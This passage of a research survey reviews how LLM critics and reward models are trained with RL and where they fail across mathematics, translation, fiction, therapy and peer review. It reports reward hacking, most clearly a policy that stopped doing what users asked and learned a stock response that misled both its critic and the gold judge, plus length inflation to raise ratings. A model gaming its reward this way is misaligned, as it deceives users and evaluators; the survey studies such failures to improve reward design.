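where α and β are constants fitted for each proxy. The gold score peaks at *d* = α/2β and is back at its starting level at *d* = α/β. Larger proxies reached a higher peak, but still passed it. This decline is called overoptimization.

Policies commonly raise their ratings by writing longer answers. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to answer medical questions, with OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b as the critic. The share of its responses that reached a limit of about 4,000 characters rose from 4% before training to 97% afterwards. Its score fell from 0.266 to 0.208 on a test that cut responses off at that limit, although it improved on a test that allowed longer responses. With GPT-4o-mini as the critic, a penalty for length cut the average response from 3,869 characters to 1,815 and raised the score on the test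 with the limit from 0.296 to 0.314.

### Similar agreement, opposite results

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (March 2026), Liu, Yu and colleagues repeated the design of Gao and colleagues with modern critics. Their gold standard was gpt-oss-120b, which scored answers from 0 to 9 after long reasoning. They used about 164,000 of its ratings to train critics from Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. They then used each critic to train three policies with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps, and gpt-oss-120b scored the policies on 1,000 new requests.

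The non-reasoning critics learned to output the gold score directly. The reasoning critics first learned to imitate the gold model's written reasoning as well as its scores, then went through RL. The reward was 1 minus the squared error divided by 81, the largest possible squared error, or −1 for an unusable score. An error of one point gave a reward of 0.99, and an error of three points gave 0.89. RL mostly fixed formatting, reducing the share of malformed outputs from 5–10% to under 1%, so the main difference between the two groups was that the reasoning critics had learned to imitate the gold model's reasoning.

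The table shows each critic's agreement with the gold model on 738 ordinary examples (Krippendorff's alpha, multiplied by 100) and how the gold model's scores changed for the policies that critic trained.

| Critic | Agreement | Gold scores late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning, given rubrics by the gold model | 89.72 | Collapsed |
| 8B, copied reasoning, then RL | 89.34 | Rose to a high level |
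| 14B, no reasoning | 87.82 | Collapsed |
| 8B, reasoning trained by RL alone | 85.99 | Collapsed |
| 4B, copied reasoning, then RL | 85.94 | Rose to a high level |
| 4B, reasoning trained by RL alone | 85.10 | Collapsed |

Agreement would have been a poor way to choose among these critics. The one with the highest agreement failed, while a 4-billion-parameter critic with lower agreement than three of the failures succeeded by the gold model's standard. Every critic used in training ended up giving its policies close to the maximum score. Larger non-reasoning critics delayed the collapse and produced a higher peak, much like the larger proxies in the 2022 study. A penalty for drifting from the original policy didn't prevent the collapse.

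Liu and colleagues also trained 8-billion-parameter critics to copy reasoning of different lengths. Agreement fell from 89.34 with about 980 tokens to 85.99 with 200 and 79.88 with 43. The policies trained with the critic that copied the shortest reasoning suffered most from overoptimization. Agreement therefore predicted the outcome among these three critics, but it did not when critics had learned to judge in different ways.

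The reasoning critics' success was also misleading. The gold scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then jumped. When Liu and colleagues read outputs from the Llama 3.1 8B policy trained by the 4-billion-parameter critic, they found that it had stopped doing what users asked and had instead learned a standard kind of response that misled critics into rating it as a good answer. All of the more than 100 outputs they inspected were of this kind. The gold model's instructions already included protections against manipulation, and several attempts to strengthen them didn't solve the problem.

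The same strategy worked on a different critic in a public benchmark. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard 2.0, where GPT-4.1 compared the policy's outputs with those of Gemini 2.0 Flash, the policy scored 89.6%. That put a small model ahead of DeepSeek-R1 (89.2%) and close to OpenAI's o3 (92.4%). The policy scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's harder prompts, and policies trained from the two other base models did less well. But in a further experiment, a policy trained with an 8-billion-parameter pairwise critic scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the harder prompts, again with misleading outputs.

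In this experiment, a critic's rating could misrepresent an answer's quality because the critic differed from the gold model or because the gold model was itself wrong. The policies exploited differences between the non-reasoning critics and the gold model, and the gold scores revealed this. The better reasoning critics apparently copied the gold model so closely that both overrated the same outputs. This is arguably worse for a developer, because a stronger model's scores, which would normally serve as an independent check, also went up. Human gold labels don't solve this problem if the outputs can also mislead the people who provide the labels.

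### A critic must separate the answers

A critic can also fail as a trainer without being misled. If it gives all eight answers in a GRPO group a score of 0.8, the policy learns nothing from them, even if 0.8 is the right score for each one.

Razin, Wang and colleagues study a more general version of this problem in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025). They prove that training becomes very slow when the variance of rewards across a policy's own answers is low, no matter how accurately the reward model ranks the answers. In ordinary policy-gradient training, an update shifts an answer's weight in proportion to

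p(r − r̄)

where *p* is the answer's current probability, *r* its reward and *r̄* the policy's average reward. If all the rewards are close to the average, all the shifts are small.

Suppose a policy is equally likely to give each of three answers, whose true qualities are 0, 0.5 and 1. The first critic scores them 0.49, 0.50 and 0.51, which ranks them correctly. The second scores them 0, 1 and 0.8, which swaps the best two. In the first small update, the second critic raises the policy's average quality 40 times as fast as the first. After enough training, however, the second critic leads the policy to the answer with quality 0.5, while the first leads it to the best answer.

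GRPO reduces this disadvantage by dividing by the standard deviation, which turns the first critic's tiny differences into full-sized updates. But if the critic rounds its scores to one decimal place, all three become 0.5 and there are no differences to enlarge. If its scores vary randomly by 0.05 from call to call, the division mostly enlarges noise. The variance also depends on the policy. A critic that easily separates a weak model's answers may give all of a stronger model's answers nearly the same score. As Razin and colleagues point out, a reward model can therefore train one policy well and another poorly.

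*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a simple way to get more varied rewards. Critics checked answers to medical and scientific questions against a rubric, one criterion at a time, and the reward was the weighted share of the criteria met. The critic answered true or false for each criterion in one format and rated it from 0 to 10 in the other. The researchers trained two small policies with each of two critics and had gpt-oss-120b score the results on four tests.

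Policies trained with ratings did better in 10 of the 16 comparisons. That is weak evidence by itself, since 16 coin flips would produce at least 10 heads about 23% of the time, and many of the differences were no larger than the variation between runs. The pattern was clearer with the stronger critic, gpt-oss-20b, where they did better in seven of eight comparisons. Ratings reduced the share of tied answers in all eight training settings, and the share of groups with no differences in seven of them.

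Ratings were not consistently more accurate than true/false verdicts. With gpt-oss-20b, they matched the gold labels less often in all four settings, even though they helped training most with this critic. With the weaker critic, they usually matched the labels more often but won only three of eight training comparisons. The gold labels were the majority vote of three models, gpt-oss-120b, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2, so lower "accuracy" here means less agreement with stronger models. One of the three also scored the final policies. Ratings were also more stable than true/false verdicts in seven of eight settings, so fewer ties may not be the only reason they helped.

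Zhang and colleagues also varied whether the critic explained its verdict. In 12 of 16 settings, policies did best when the critic gave its verdict before its explanation, especially with the weaker critic. The researchers suggest that a wrong explanation can lead a weak critic to a wrong verdict. Giving the verdict first didn't consistently reduce ties, so avoiding ties is only part of what makes a critic useful in training.

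Averaging several ratings can break ties and reduce noise. The critic in *CE-RM* writes one set of criteria for each request, then uses it to give every answer a pointwise score in half-point steps. It needs eight ratings for a group of eight answers, while a pairwise critic would need 28 comparisons to cover every pair. The table compares it with CompassJudger, an older and larger pointwise critic. Each critic trained the same 8-billion-parameter policy for 250 steps.

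| Critic used in training | Critic's average on five benchmarks | Policy on original Arena-Hard | Policy on Arena-Hard 2.0 creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 66.5 | 14.4 |
| CompassJudger, 32B | 56.5 | 75.0 | 27.1 |
| *CE-RM*, 4B | 77.4 | 75.7 | 42.9 |
| *CE-RM*, average of four ratings | 80.2 | 78.3 | 48.0 |

Agreement ranked these critics correctly but predicted the size of the benefit poorly. *CE-RM*'s 21-point advantage on critic benchmarks led to a gain of less than one point on one policy test and nearly 16 on the other. The last two rows use the same critic, so the extra gains come from averaging its ratings. Both Arena-Hard tests use language models as judges, though, and the policy trained by Liu and colleagues misled one of those judges. Their policies took at least 700 steps to find the misleading strategy, so a run of 250 steps gives little evidence about whether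 *CE-RM* would resist it.

### Filtering out noise and disagreement

Fine-grained ratings help only if the differences between them are real. In *RAR²*, Yin, Huang and colleagues (2026) use stability to decide which rubric criteria should count. Their critic judges every answer in a group five times on each criterion. They then estimate what share of the variance in the answers' average scores comes from differences between answers rather than noise. In the earlier example of two outputs that pass 90% and 70% of the time, this share would be only 25% with five verdicts each. The method aims to keep criteria for which the share is at least half. Estimates from a single group of 16 answers are rough, so they calculate the probability that the share reaches half and drop the criterion for the whole group if that probability is below 0.55. They also keep a criterion if there is too little evidence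 to judge it or if the rubric gives it a very high weight.

They trained policies with 4 and 30 billion parameters on medical, legal, financial and other professional questions. Compared with training on the full rubric, the filter raised the average score from 30.62 to 33.71 for the smaller policy and from 43.85 to 47.51 for the larger one. The comparison runs also averaged five verdicts per criterion, so the gains came from the filter and not from extra calls. POW3R, a rival method that favours criteria with a lot of contrast but doesn't check whether that contrast is noise, achieved about half the gain.

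Removing criteria at random made the smaller policy worse on every test, so having fewer criteria doesn't explain the improvement. But the improvement depends on the filter's threshold. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors, the smaller policy scored 46.2 without the filter, 46.7 with a threshold of 0.40, 49.7 with 0.55 and 44.6 with 0.70. The strictest filter removed a quarter of the criteria on that benchmark, and many of them were presumably useful.

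The filter keeps repeatable verdicts, but these aren't necessarily right. When Yin and colleagues made the critic deterministic, its verdicts became more stable, but its agreement with experts fell by more than 15%. They therefore kept the critic's more variable reasoning and filtered its verdicts afterwards.

They report that their filtered training signal agreed with experts on more than 95% of decisions. On the legal and financial questions, wrong pass/fail verdicts fell from 27.8% of decisions to 1.8% with gpt-oss-120b as the critic. Filtering can't explain all of that 26-percentage-point drop, because it removed only about 15% of decisions. The rest must come from changes in the critic's verdicts or the experts' labels between the two comparisons. A blind test of the trained policies is more convincing. Experts preferred the policy trained with filtering on 72 of 100 medical questions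 and the one trained without it on 9. On 100 legal and financial questions, they preferred the filtered policy on 79 and the unfiltered one on 18.

Calling one critic repeatedly can't reveal an error it makes every time, but a different critic may not make that error. Liu, Harrington and colleagues tested this with pairs of critics that rate medical answers from 1 to 5. The choice of critic made a large difference. Policies trained by five different critics scored between 0.296 and 0.339 on HealthBench, up from 0.257 before training. Averaging two critics' ratings did not improve on the better critic alone. A policy trained on the average of Gemini's and DeepSeek's ratings scored 0.307, while the policies trained by each critic alone scored 0.296 and 0.338.

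They then left out answers on which the two ratings differed by more than 1.2 points, by giving each one the average reward of the rest of its group so that its advantage was zero. This raised the score for Gemini and DeepSeek from 0.307 to 0.347. A second change gave more weight to the more certain critic, based on the probabilities it assigned to each rating. With DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, weighting alone gave 0.330, which was below the 0.339 for the best single critic. Combining weighting with leaving out disputed answers gave 0.364.

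The gain may be less reliable than it looks. In a test on 1,000 questions with Gemini and DeepSeek, the method scored 0.330 when it dropped about 5% of answers, 0.273 when it dropped 2%, and 0.314 when it dropped none. Treating 3% of answers differently seems unlikely to matter that much, so chance differences between training runs may be large. The confidence intervals for HealthBench account for the choice of test questions but not for variation between runs. GPT-4o-mini was both a training critic and the HealthBench grader, though the combined method still came first when a model from another family regraded the answers. On GPQA, where an answer key determines what is correct, the combined method scored 0.412 against 0.406 for the best single critic, a difference that was not statistically significant over five runs.

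Filters like these can miss the misleading outputs that Liu and colleagues found. Those outputs misled two different models, so a filter that removes answers on which critics disagree might let them through. A filter that removes noisy criteria would keep any criterion on which the critic was consistently misled. Dropping disputed answers can also discard cases in which one critic noticed a real danger that the other missed.

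### Rewarding the critic for corrections

A developer can instead reward a critic for the improvement its comments cause. Xi and colleagues found that this reward alone makes critics too cautious or too eager, and they solved the problem by first training the critic's verdicts. The table shows the percentage of mathematics problems a model solved in one attempt without a critic, and after revising its answer with each of three kinds of critic. CTRL is an earlier method that rewards only the revised answer.

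| Model and test | No critic | Supervised critic | CTRL | *Critique-RL* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, MATH | 36.9 | 44.2 | 46.1 | 48.6 |
| 3B, GSM8K | 66.0 | 69.1 | 70.6 | 75.9 |
| 3B, AQuA | 50.0 | 46.5 | 53.5 | 56.7 |
| 7B, MATH | 45.7 | 51.8 | 53.9 | 58.4 |
| 7B, GSM8K | 75.7 | 78.8 | 81.4 | 87.7 |
| 7B, AQuA | 63.4 | 59.5 | 65.0 | 65.8 |

A second attempt can help even without useful criticism, so it is more informative to compare critics with each other. *Critique-RL* came first in every row, and on AQuA the supervised critics did more harm than good. Better verdicts explain part of the advantage. On MATH, the smaller *Critique-RL* critic judged 82.8% of answers correctly, compared with 69.3% for CTRL. When Xi and colleagues used the answer key to tell the critic which answers were wrong, the model's success rate rose from 48.6% to 53.3%, so mistaken verdicts had still lowered it by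 almost five points. The critic also helped on two sets of problems outside its training data, by 7.6 and 1.7 points for the smaller model.

These results measure how well a critic helps a model revise an answer. They don't show how good a policy would become if it trained on the critic's ratings, because the answering model's weights stay fixed.

Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ReCrit*, train the other side of the exchange. Their program responds to a model's answer with a stock comment that challenges it, asks for a check or expresses support, and the model then answers again. The comment contains no information about the right answer. The model's reward depends on how the two answers compare:

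| First answer | Second answer | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 1 |
| Right | Right | 0.6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | −0.1 |
| Right | Wrong | −1 |

A model could get more reward by answering wrong and then correcting itself than by answering correctly the first time. Xu, Zhou and colleagues limit this incentive by focusing the training on the second answer. First-answer accuracy fell slightly on all three science benchmarks for the 4-billion-parameter model, but not for the 9-billion-parameter one.

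Average accuracy after the comment rose from 38.15% to 51.49% for the smaller model and from 45.40% to 55.59% for the larger. Rewarding only the second answer left the larger model's accuracy almost unchanged, at 45.03%, while a reward that separated the four outcomes raised it to 50.12%. About a quarter of the larger model's total gain came from an extra model that reads the exchange and chooses the final answer, but this extra model also increased the share of questions on which a right answer became wrong, from 1.68% to 4.58%. The experiment shows that a model can learn to use a prompt to reconsider, but it doesn't train a critic to find the mistake.

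*ProCrit* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar reward to a critic that helps another model decide whether a picture and its caption are sarcastic. The critic reads the model's reasoning, gives it a score from 0 to 2 and writes feedback, and the model tries again. The reward for feedback is 1 if the model's label changes from wrong to right, −1 if it changes from right to wrong, and 0 otherwise. The critic gets a separate reward for giving high scores to reasoning with the right label and low scores to reasoning with the wrong one, so it learns to judge answers as well as improve them, as in *Critique-RL*. After the critic is trained, the answering model is trained with RL, using the critic's scores as part of its reward.

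All three methods need a way to check whether an answer changed from wrong to right. Mathematics problems have answer keys, and Xu, Zhou and colleagues limited their tests to questions with fixed answers because open-ended tasks would need stronger judges. For sarcasm, the key is a gold label, so the reward is still a form of agreement. If an annotator misread the text, a critic that persuades the model to adopt the same reading earns 1 for a correction. An essay or a piece of advice may have no key, so another language model has to decide whether the revision is better, as in the writing experiments of Kim and colleagues. The critic can then earn reward by steering revisions towards whatever that model overrates.

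## In which domains do critics trained this way succeed, and where do they fail?

Training made J1-70B, Whitehouse and colleagues' largest critic, much better at judging answers that can be checked, but hardly better at predicting what people prefer. On PPE Correctness, which contains pairs of checkable answers, it matched 72.9% of labels, compared with 65.7% for its starting model, Llama 3.3 70B. On PPE Preference, which contains about 10,200 pairs that visitors to the Chatbot Arena website had voted on, J1-70B matched 66.3% and Llama 65.9%.

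RL may help where answers can be checked, but the results could also reflect how noisy each test's labels are and how closely each test resembles the training data. Scores for other models help distinguish between these explanations.

| Model | PPE Correctness (%) | PPE Preference (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, untrained as a critic | 65.7 | 65.9 |
| EvalPlanner-70B, same training pairs as J1 | 70.2 | 65.6 |
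| Llama 70B, imitating DeepSeek-R1's reasoning | 71.1 | 66.1 |
| J1-70B | 72.9 | 66.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 76.5 | 68.0 |
| DeepSeek's 27B scalar reward model | 66.7 | 68.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained as a critic | 54.7 | 56.4 |
| J1-8B | 59.2 | 60.3 |

Evenly spread label noise isn't enough to explain why the observed improvement was only 0.4 points. If each vote matches the majority's preference with probability *g*, an improvement in predicting that preference shows up at only 2*g* − 1 times its size. DeepSeek's reward model matched 68.3% of labels, so *g* would have to be at least 0.683, and an improvement of 7.2 points would still appear as at least 2.6. Chance could shift the observed 0.4 by only about a point. Unevenly spread noise could explain the small improvement. If 40% of pairs had a winner everyone agreed on and the rest were toss-ups, a perfect critic would match only 70% of labels,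 and a model that started at 65.9% would have little left to gain.

The training pairs are another possible cause. In them, the worse response answered an altered request or got a mathematics problem wrong. Spotting such faults is different from choosing between two answers that both do what the user asked. EvalPlanner, trained on the same pairs by another method, also improved only on checkable answers. But a version of Llama 70B trained on 800,000 examples of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning instead of these pairs showed the same pattern, so the synthetic pairs can't be the whole explanation.

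The smaller critic, J1-8B, gained 4.5 points on checkable answers and 3.9 on preferences, so the same training can improve predictions of preference when the base model is weak. Perhaps the larger model already predicted people's preferences nearly as well as these pairs could train it to, but could still learn to check answers more carefully.

Whitehouse and colleagues also conclude that J1-70B beats DeepSeek-R1 on tasks without checkable answers, based on the chat and safety categories of RewardBench. But DeepSeek-R1 scored higher on PPE Preference, where the labels are people's votes.

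For other domains, it helps to ask whether anyone can check a rating, how much experts agree on it, and how much training improved the base model.

### Mathematics and code

Even among checkable answers, J1's gains varied by subject. The table breaks down PPE Correctness by the benchmark that supplied the questions.

| Benchmark | Llama 70B | J1-70B | Llama 8B | J1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 73.1 | 86.0 | 62.9 | 70.0 |
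| MMLU-Pro (many academic subjects) | 72.1 | 79.0 | 56.3 | 65.6 |
| MBPP-Plus (short programs) | 59.6 | 66.0 | 50.1 | 53.1 |
| IFEval (following precise instructions) | 62.3 | 67.3 | 52.8 | 54.0 |
| GPQA (advanced science) | 61.2 | 65.9 | 51.4 | 53.2 |

The 70-billion-parameter critic gained most on MATH, which supplied 5,000 of its training problems. Its method also suits math. Whitehouse and colleagues observed that their critics learned to write their own reference answer and compare the responses with it, which works if the critic can solve the problem. On GPQA, a critic may lack the scientific knowledge to do so, and training on 22,000 pairs about other topics won't supply it.

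J1-70B gained 6.4 points on code even though code had no dedicated share of the training data. But two older scalar reward models, each with 27 billion parameters, scored higher on code, at 68.8% and 69.1%. One of them scored 46.2% on MATH, worse than chance, so skill at judging one checkable subject doesn't guarantee skill at another. J1-8B was barely better than chance on code. A critic that only reads a program has to predict what it would do, which a developer can check by running tests. The critic is more useful for qualities that tests don't cover, such as whether the code is easy to maintain, but MBPP-Plus doesn't measure those.

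### Translation

Translation has no answer key because most sentences have many good translations, but bilingual readers can point to particular errors. The ratings depend heavily on who the readers are. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) collected new ratings of translations from the 2020 round of WMT, an annual translation competition. Professional translators marked individual errors, with 5 penalty points for most major errors and 1 for most minor ones. Other professionals and a group of crowdworkers gave overall scores from 0 to 6. The table shows the rankings of four of the ten sets of Chinese–English translations. The official WMT ranking covers only nine of the ten.

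| Translations by | Official WMT crowd | Crowd, 0–6 scores | Professionals, 0–6 scores | Professionals, marked errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A human translator | 9 | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| VolcTrans | 1 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| DiDi | 2 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| THUNLP | 8 | 1 | 7 | 7 |

The official crowd ranked the human translator last, behind eight machines, while the professionals ranked both human translators in the study above every machine. The two groups of professionals ranked these four sets identically despite using different methods, so the kind of rater seems to matter more than the form of the rating. Some of the crowd's disagreement is probably noise, since crowdworkers scored each segment about once and professionals three times. The official crowd also compared each translation with a reference translation instead of the Chinese original, which can penalize a good translation for being worded differently.

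A critic rewarded for matching the official crowdworker ratings could learn to prefer machine translations to better human ones. Freitag and colleagues also found that some automatic metrics agreed with the professionals' ratings more closely than the crowdworkers did. Evaluating a metric by its agreement with crowdworkers could therefore underrate a good one.

Developers of newer metrics have mostly accepted this point. *Remedy* (2025), which introduced a scalar reward model for translation, describes the professionals' error ratings as more reliable than crowdsourced scores for high-quality translations. Its successor, *Remedy-R* (Tan, Mitani and colleagues, 2025), uses RL to train a reasoning critic on about 60,000 pairs built from professional ratings of the 2020 translations. The critic discusses accuracy, fluency and completeness, then scores both translations from 0 to 100. Its reward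 is zero if it ranks them wrongly. If it ranks them correctly, the reward is 1 minus a penalty for the distance between its scores and the human ones. The penalty grows slowly for errors of up to five points and faster after that.

If the professionals' scores are 90 and 70, a critic that gives 88 and 75 earns 1 − 0.29β, where β sets the strength of the penalty. The formula, as written, puts no upper limit on the penalty. If the human scores are 100 and 0, a critic that gives 100 and 99 gets the ranking right but would earn less than a critic that gets it wrong, unless β is below about 0.1.

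Tan and colleagues report that their critic was competitive with leading scalar metrics and GPT-4-based judges on data from 2022 to 2024. Its comments also helped four families of models improve their translations across 11 language pairs, although the critic had trained on only two. This is evidence that it learned something general about translation errors. But being competitive is a modest result for the ratings themselves. The critic's main advantage over a scalar metric is that a translator can read and use its comments.

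Those comments can omit serious errors. In Tan and colleagues' example, the English speaker is willing to "buy fewer things that are more expensive" so that workers earn a living wage. The German translation has "weniger teure Dinge", which most naturally means "less expensive things", reversing the point. The critic correctly flags two other phrases but not this one, and gives a score of 65. The reward depends only on the scores, so it doesn't penalize the omission. Tan and colleagues tried adding a penalty for poor explanations, but it had only a marginal effect.

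*Beyond Scalar Scores* (2026) uses GRPO to train a critic for translations, including from English into Malayalam. It rewards the critic's explanation by comparing its description of a translation with a synthetic description treated as correct. This gives the critic more to learn from than a single score, but also trains it to match any mistakes in the synthetic descriptions.

### Creative writing

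The largest gain over an untrained model is in story writing, where nobody can check the answer. In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2026) trained critics to predict which of two stories got more upvotes on r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people write stories in response to prompts. Llama 3.1 8B was right on 58.1% of test pairs when prompted as a critic, and 78% after training. The best untrained model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached 73%. These critics learned through supervised training, so the comparison shows what gold labels can teach in this domain but doesn't show what RL adds.

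The result is also relevant to J1's small gain on preferences, because it shows that a critic can learn a great deal about people's tastes when its training and test labels come from the same community. The labels were also cleaner than single votes, because Fein and colleagues dropped stories with fewer than 10 upvotes and pairs with similar numbers of upvotes. They kept only pairs in which the more popular story was posted later, so longer visibility couldn't explain its extra upvotes. They also balanced the lengths, because the more popular story was the longer one in 65% of pairs. Without this balancing, a 1-billion-parameter critic reached only about 70% accuracy and nearly always favoured the longer story.

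Trained critics did worse when they reasoned before giving a verdict. A critic that gave only a verdict reached about 78%, while one that wrote out its reasons first reached 72%. The reasoning critic had learned its reasoning from GPT-4.1, which scored only 70.2% on this test, so it may have copied GPT-4.1's mistakes about what makes a story popular. RL could in principle avoid this by rewarding only reasoning that leads to the right verdict, but the experiment didn't try this approach.

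It is much less clear whether these critics learned to recognize good writing. Fein and colleagues used GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o to generate 64 new stories for each of 40 prompts, then asked 46 crowdworkers to compare the stories their critic ranked highest and lowest for each prompt. The crowdworkers chose the higher-ranked story 56.4% of the time, which is a weak result given that the two stories were at opposite ends of the critic's ranking.

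On five other sets of writing comparisons, mostly involving edited or AI-generated text, the critic scored 66.8%, 53.8%, 50.2%, 47.8% and 47.2%. Four of the five are close to chance. Fein and colleagues point out that these tests differ greatly from theirs, which compare whole stories written by people. But a developer who wanted to train a policy to write fiction would need a critic that works on AI-generated stories. The readers of one forum also have particular tastes. In 50 pairs that Fein and colleagues read, the winning stories often had a twist or surprising humour. A policy trained on this critic's ratings might learn to end every story with a twist or a joke.

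### Therapy

The Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale is comparable to HealthBench's medical rubrics. Trained raters use it to score a session of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) from 0 to 6 on each of 11 skills. *TherapyGym* (Huang, Chbeir et al., 2026) used the scale to train a small model, Qwen3-4B, as a therapist for simulated patients. The critic was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was given instructions and examples but no critic training, so the experiment is mainly informative about what a critic should measure.

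Two CBT practitioners rated 116 simulated sessions, including 23 that both rated. To make the reward more reliable, the researchers excluded skills on which the practitioners' agreement fell below 0.35. This removed guided discovery (helping patients explore a problem and draw their own conclusions) and the application of CBT techniques (such as testing a belief through an experiment), both of which are central to CBT.

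The table compares the two dropped skills with three that stayed in the reward. The fourth column shows how much higher the critic scored high-quality counselling sessions than low-quality ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. It comes from a separate test on 133 real sessions, which the dataset's creators had labelled as high or low quality.

| Skill | Krippendorff's alpha | Rank correlation between practitioners | Gap between good and poor sessions | In the reward |
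|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided discovery | 0.23 | 0.54 | 0.37 | No |
| Applying CBT techniques | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.26 | No |
| Interpersonal effectiveness | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.45 | Yes |
| Setting an agenda | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.11 | Yes |
| Assigning homework | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.09 | Yes |

The cut-off was close to arbitrary for some skills. The alphas for interpersonal effectiveness and CBT techniques differed by only 0.02, while the margin of error on an alpha from 23 sessions can be around 0.3. The choice of statistic also mattered. The practitioners ranked sessions more similarly on guided discovery than on interpersonal effectiveness, so guided discovery's alpha may be low partly because one practitioner scored it more harshly. That could be corrected without dropping the skill.

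More importantly, agreement was a poor guide to which skills mattered. The critic's scores for guided discovery separated good sessions from poor ones with the strongest statistical evidence of any skill, while its scores for homework barely separated them. Two people can easily agree on whether a therapist assigned homework. It is harder to agree on whether a question helped the patient reach an insight. An agreement criterion therefore tends to keep what is easy to observe. (The real sessions were general counselling and not courses of CBT, so homework may have mattered less in them.)

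The narrower reward did not visibly harm the trained therapist. The critic's scores rose from 0.11 to 0.75 for guided discovery and from 0.07 to 0.63 for CBT techniques, although neither skill was rewarded. The practitioners, who didn't know which sessions came from the trained model, confirmed an average gain from 0.15 to 0.57 on the nine rewarded skills. A clinician from outside the project found a similar gain on 20 sessions. But no human scores are reported for the two dropped skills, so the evidence for their gains comes only from the critic. The criterion meant to make the reward more reliable therefore also reduced the range of skills that people checked.

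Agreement on safety was uneven as well. The practitioners found 26 sessions in which the therapist failed to deal with a crisis. The critic caught 21 of these and wrongly flagged 31 others. Huang, Chbeir and colleagues reasonably prefer false alarms to missed failures, but the therapist model loses no reward in training for failures the critic misses. The safety penalty still helped. The critic found safety failures at a rate of 0.13 in the model trained with the penalty, 0.43 in the model trained without it, and 0.38 in the untrained model.

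### Peer review

Expert reviewers can reach different decisions about the same paper. In 2014 the organizers of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, sent 170 of its 1,678 submissions to two separate committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) describes how they split the reviewers at random but the senior reviewers by hand, so that both committees had the necessary expertise. The committees disagreed about whether to accept 43 of the 166 papers that completed the process, or 25.9%.

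A repeat in 2021 gave similar results. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) reports that the committees disagreed on 23.0% of papers, with an acceptance rate of 22.7%. Two committees that accepted papers at random at that rate would disagree on 35.1% (2 × 0.227 × 0.773), so Cohen's kappa is 1 − 0.230/0.351, or about 0.35. If both committees accept at the same rate, each would reject about half the papers the other accepts. They agreed even less on the best papers. One committee picked 29 papers for special presentations and the other picked 25, but only three papers were on both lists.

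A critic that predicts one committee's decisions therefore has a noisy target. *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (Su, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to write reviews rather than predict ratings, using 72,000 examples from a collection of reviews and rebuttals from three conferences. Of the five parts of its reward, one was the similarity between its review and a human one, measured by a separate model, and programs checked the other four. The table shows roughly how each part changed, with the similarity reward calculated from the average similarity score.

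| Part of the reward | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to a human review | −0.46 | −0.18 |
| Required sections and length | 1.49 | 1.50 |
| Suitable number of literature searches | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| Correctly formatted citations | −0.93 | 0.79 |
| Cited papers actually found by searching | −0.82 | 0.86 |
| Total | 0.05 | 3.97 |

The two citation rewards account for about 86% of the improvement, and similarity to human reviews for only 7%. The critic became much better at citations, which a program can check. This is useful because a review that cites an invented paper wastes the authors' time. But a citation can be real without supporting the criticism, and none of these rewards directly tests whether the weaknesses the critic describes are real.

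Human annotators preferred the trained critic's reviews to human-written ones 85% of the time, compared with 80% for its base model and 90% for GPT-5.2, which had no special training. All the reported rates are multiples of 5%, which suggests about 20 comparisons per model. If so, the trained critic won only one more comparison than its base model. Su and colleagues call the improvement meaningful, but this test is too small to show it. All three models may also have scored high because annotators like thorough, well-organized reviews, whether or not the criticisms are sound.

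The researchers had good reason to avoid using a language model as the judge, because its results varied between runs and when the order of the reviews was reversed. In three repeated runs comparing the trained critic with its base model, the trained critic won 60%, 50% and 35% of comparisons. With the reviews in the opposite order, it won 35%, 25% and 45%.

### New questions and newer models

Even where answers are checkable, a trained critic can become outdated. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, tested this on difficult mathematics problems. They divided nine models into a weaker, mostly older group that solved 17–26% of the problems and a stronger group that solved 42–50%. Each test pair had one right and one wrong answer from the same model, and a critic had to pick the right one whichever came first. They trained three base models as critics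 using supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimization or both. They did not use online RL, so its effect on shelf life remains an open question.

All nine critics trained on the weaker models' answers scored lower on the stronger models' answers than on the weaker models' answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. Part of this drop may come from harder test pairs, because a strong model's mistakes can be more subtle. A second comparison controls for difficulty by testing all critics on the stronger models' answers. Critics trained on such answers beat those trained on the weaker models' answers by 0.3 to 7.6 points. The gain was at most 2 points with supervised fine-tuning alone and at least 4 points whenever preference optimization was involved.

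A critic can be updated for stronger models without retraining it from scratch. Singh and colleagues used preference optimization to train critics on weaker models' answers, then continued training them on stronger models' answers. One of the three then matched a critic trained from scratch on the stronger models' answers, and the other two came within 0.7 and 3.3 points. Newer critics also remained usable on older models' answers, scoring between 3.3 points worse and 2.1 points better than critics trained for those answers.

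Critics lost more accuracy on unfamiliar questions. Singh and colleagues tested the critic on new answers to both training questions and unseen questions. Accuracy was lower on the unseen questions in 17 of 18 comparisons, by up to 10.2 points. The critic had seen none of the answers before, so it must have learned something about the training questions themselves. It may have remembered the solutions, which would let it check a final answer without following the working. A developer who tested such a critic on familiar questions would overestimate how well it judges answers to new ones.

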